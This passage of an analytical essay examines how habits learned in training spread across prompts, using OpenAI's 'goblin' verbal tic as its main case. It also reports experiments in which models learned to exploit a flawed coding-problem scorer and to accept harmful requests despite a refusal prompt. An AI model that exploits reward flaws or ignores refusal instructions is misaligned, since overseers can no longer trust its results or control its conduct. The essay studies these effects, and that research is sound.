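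Giordani tested whether the purpose of the examples matters by comparing the gradients for insecure code with those for the same code in an educational setting, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposing directions. This result may overstate how much the model's training responds to intent, because Giordani first subtracted an average from the gradients. If this was the average over both sets, subtracting it would exaggerate a small difference. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Nadaf, who did not isolate the difference in this way, found that the first training step pushed the model towards misalignment almost equally in both settings.

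Tracking the persona feature in the matched security-class experiment would be more decisive. In that experiment, the teacher wants faulty code in one set of examples and safe code in the other. If the feature strengthened much more when the teacher had wanted safe code, the better explanation would be that the model had inferred a character. If it strengthened equally in both sets, the feature might still represent a character, but not one the model had inferred from the purpose of the code.

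## A case from deployed models: OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional setting. It is the best-documented case of apparent leakage in a commercial product. Because nobody planned it as an experiment, OpenAI had to infer the cause from its records, whereas researchers who train a model on a single fact know exactly what they changed.

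### How OpenAI traced the habit

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though these percentages don't show how common either word was. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

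A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting added a system prompt with a description of the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and an instruction to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of the gap could come from the prompt, or from users who like talking about fantasy games.

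OpenAI suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

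That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It also doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, because answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Training would have reinforced the word in either case.

### Did the habit spread beyond Nerdy?

The 175% rise is weak evidence of leakage because it covers the whole of ChatGPT, including Nerdy. If there were 100 mentions before GPT-5.1 and 275 afterwards, all 175 extra mentions could have come from Nerdy users. Nerdy would then account for at least 64% of the total, which is close to the share OpenAI later found.

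Better evidence comes from measurements during training. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. A constant trace that raised the word's score by the same amount after every prompt would produce an equal proportional rise. The habit would then look concentrated in Nerdy responses only because the word was already more common there.

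This is some evidence against the associative account, which predicts a smaller proportional rise on prompts further from the training data. But the samples may have differed only in the system prompt, in which case they weren't very far from the training data. On the inference account, the model might have become nerdier in general. If so, other signs of a nerdy character, such as enthusiasm for philosophy, should also have increased, but OpenAI reported only on the creature words.

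A controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the Nerdy prompt should have kept the goblin habit from spreading to answers given without it. They trained a small model on answers that all mentioned goblins, using one of three prompts. One of these, the "playful mentor" prompt, is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. On average, the trained model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its answers with the training prompt and in 0.4% with other prompts.

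The result was very different when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. After that earlier training alone, 46.4% of its answers under other prompts mentioned goblins, and further training under a particular prompt raised the figure to 68.0%. Training under one prompt may therefore spread more to others when the model already has a slight general habit. If later models inherited such a habit from GPT-5.1, this could help explain why Nerdy training affected them so broadly, but we can't confirm this from OpenAI's figures.

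Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with example answers, whereas OpenAI's models learned it from rewards. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a flaw in the scoring, always with a prompt that described the model as an expert programmer. Afterwards the model exploited the flaw 49.8% of the time with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to. A habit learned from rewards can evidently spread to other prompts within a single training run. However, all the tests used coding problems with the same flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how far the habit would spread to other tasks.

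### From one model to the next

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from the days before OpenAI's explanation, reports that the trend also appeared outside ChatGPT. It quotes the chatbot-comparison site Arena, which confirmed the trend in its own traffic and said it had not told the models to avoid mentioning creatures.

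The post nevertheless reports difficulty in producing goblins on demand. Asked ten times for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The post treats the lack of goblins in such tests as evidence that the habit didn't come from training feedback. Ten answers are too few to reveal a small change in probability, but the newer models also chose the word less often, which is the reverse of the trend in real conversations. The habit seems to have been a style of metaphor more than a preference for the word itself, so a test that asked for single words missed it.

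OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have carried the habit into GPT-5.5:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples.
5. The model uses the word even more readily.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

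This kind of recycling can spread a habit even if each model shows it under only one prompt. Suppose a developer collected a representative sample of ChatGPT's answers from the Nerdy period and removed the system prompts. Based on OpenAI's figures, the average answer in the sample would contain almost three times as many mentions of goblins as an answer written without Nerdy. A new model trained on the sample would learn that higher rate for ordinary conversations. It would have learned the habit directly from its examples, without any leakage from one prompt to another inside either model.

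OpenAI hasn't said whether the recycled answers came from Nerdy training or kept their original prompts. If they did keep them, the new model could learn to associate goblins with Nerdy. The post *the goblins are the paperclips* sums up the case as "The reward leaked." That may well be true of the training run in which OpenAI tracked both kinds of sample, but in GPT-5.5 the same increase could have come from the training data.

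### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This fall is not evidence that the habit weakened elsewhere, because retiring Nerdy would have reduced mentions even if the model had not changed. Based on the shares given earlier, mentions of "goblin" would drop by about 66% if responses to former Nerdy users used the word at the ordinary rate.

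The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes address the cause more directly, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause. OpenAI's account contains no measurements from a model trained after both changes.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company resorted to adding a rule to the Codex prompt. The rule, which Willison (2026) reproduces, bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command for removing the rule, for users who wanted the creatures back.

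An instruction may not fully suppress a behaviour that a model has learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, compared with 0% for the original model. OpenAI published no similar figure for goblins in Codex.

TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still mentioning goblins six days after OpenAI's explanation. During a long conversation about a presentation, it wrote lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." This shows that the habit had survived, but not how common it was. The published rule was for Codex. In a long conversation, one mention of a goblin also makes another more likely, because the model's earlier answers become part of its prompt.

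Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They recommend measuring both the share of answers that contain an expression and the share in which it is unnecessary or inappropriate. If 12 answers in 1,000 mention frogs and two of them do so for no good reason, the rates are 1.2% and 0.2%. The distinction matters here because users began experimenting with "goblin mode" once the Codex rule became public, so a later rise in mentions could simply mean that more people were asking about goblins.

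Developers may be able to prevent this kind of spread during training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt. In a model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding experiment, a similar penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the improvement in problem-solving.

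### Trolls, raccoons and pigeons

OpenAI found that its models also overused the words "troll", "ogre", "raccoon" and "pigeon", although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The overused words resemble the critical lures of a DRM list. Training rewarded "goblin", and related words became more common too, much as spreading activation would bring them to mind in a person.

The comparison works only if training did not also reward the other creatures. OpenAI's published audit compared answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", so it doesn't show how answers mentioning pigeons were scored. A reward for playful language could easily have favoured any comic animal. In that case, "pigeon" would correspond to a word on the list, and its spread could be explained without any association with goblins. Answers recycled into training could also have contained all of these creatures.

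The choice of creatures doesn't fit simple word association very well either. Elves, dwarves and dragons often appear alongside goblins in fantasy, but OpenAI didn't name them among the overused words. It did name raccoons and pigeons, which seldom appear with goblins but share their reputation as scruffy nuisances and would suit the same jokes. Association through shared features could explain this, as could a reward that happened to favour such jokes. However, OpenAI may not have listed every word, and the associations in its models may differ from what people would expect.

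### Data that could separate the explanations

OpenAI could test whether training rewarded particular words directly by taking answers that contain "goblin", replacing it with "pigeon", "dragon" or a plain word such as "bug", and scoring each version again. This would separate the effect of the word from that of the surrounding style. If the versions with "pigeon" scored no higher than those with "bug", but the model still used "pigeon" more after training, direct reward for the word could not explain the increase.

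The next step would be to measure every creature word at regular intervals during one reinforcement-learning run, with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI has already done this for goblins and gremlins. The run would have to start from a model whose training data had no excess of creature words. If unrewarded words then became more common before any of the run's answers were reused as training data, recycling could not explain the increase.

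Testing for recycling would require training at least two copies of the next model from the same starting point, one on the recycled answers and another on answers to the same requests from a model that had never received the Nerdy reward. Deleting mentions of goblins from the recycled answers might not be enough, since models can pass on a preference for cats to other models through lists of numbers.

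*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. Researchers gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters extra reward for some answers containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", to train it to produce that word whenever it saw "frobnitz". Retraining without those answers lowered the rate of the planted response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random made no difference. OpenAI could run the same comparison with the creature answers in GPT-5.5's data, using a smaller model if retraining GPT-5.5 would cost too much.

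If some of the spread remained after these checks, researchers could compare it with the associations the model had before the Nerdy training. If the associative account is right, mentions of unrewarded creatures should increase most for the creatures that were most strongly linked to the rewarded words. If the model had instead adopted a nerdy character, its ordinary answers should also show more of the other habits requested in the Nerdy prompt, including those unrelated to creatures.
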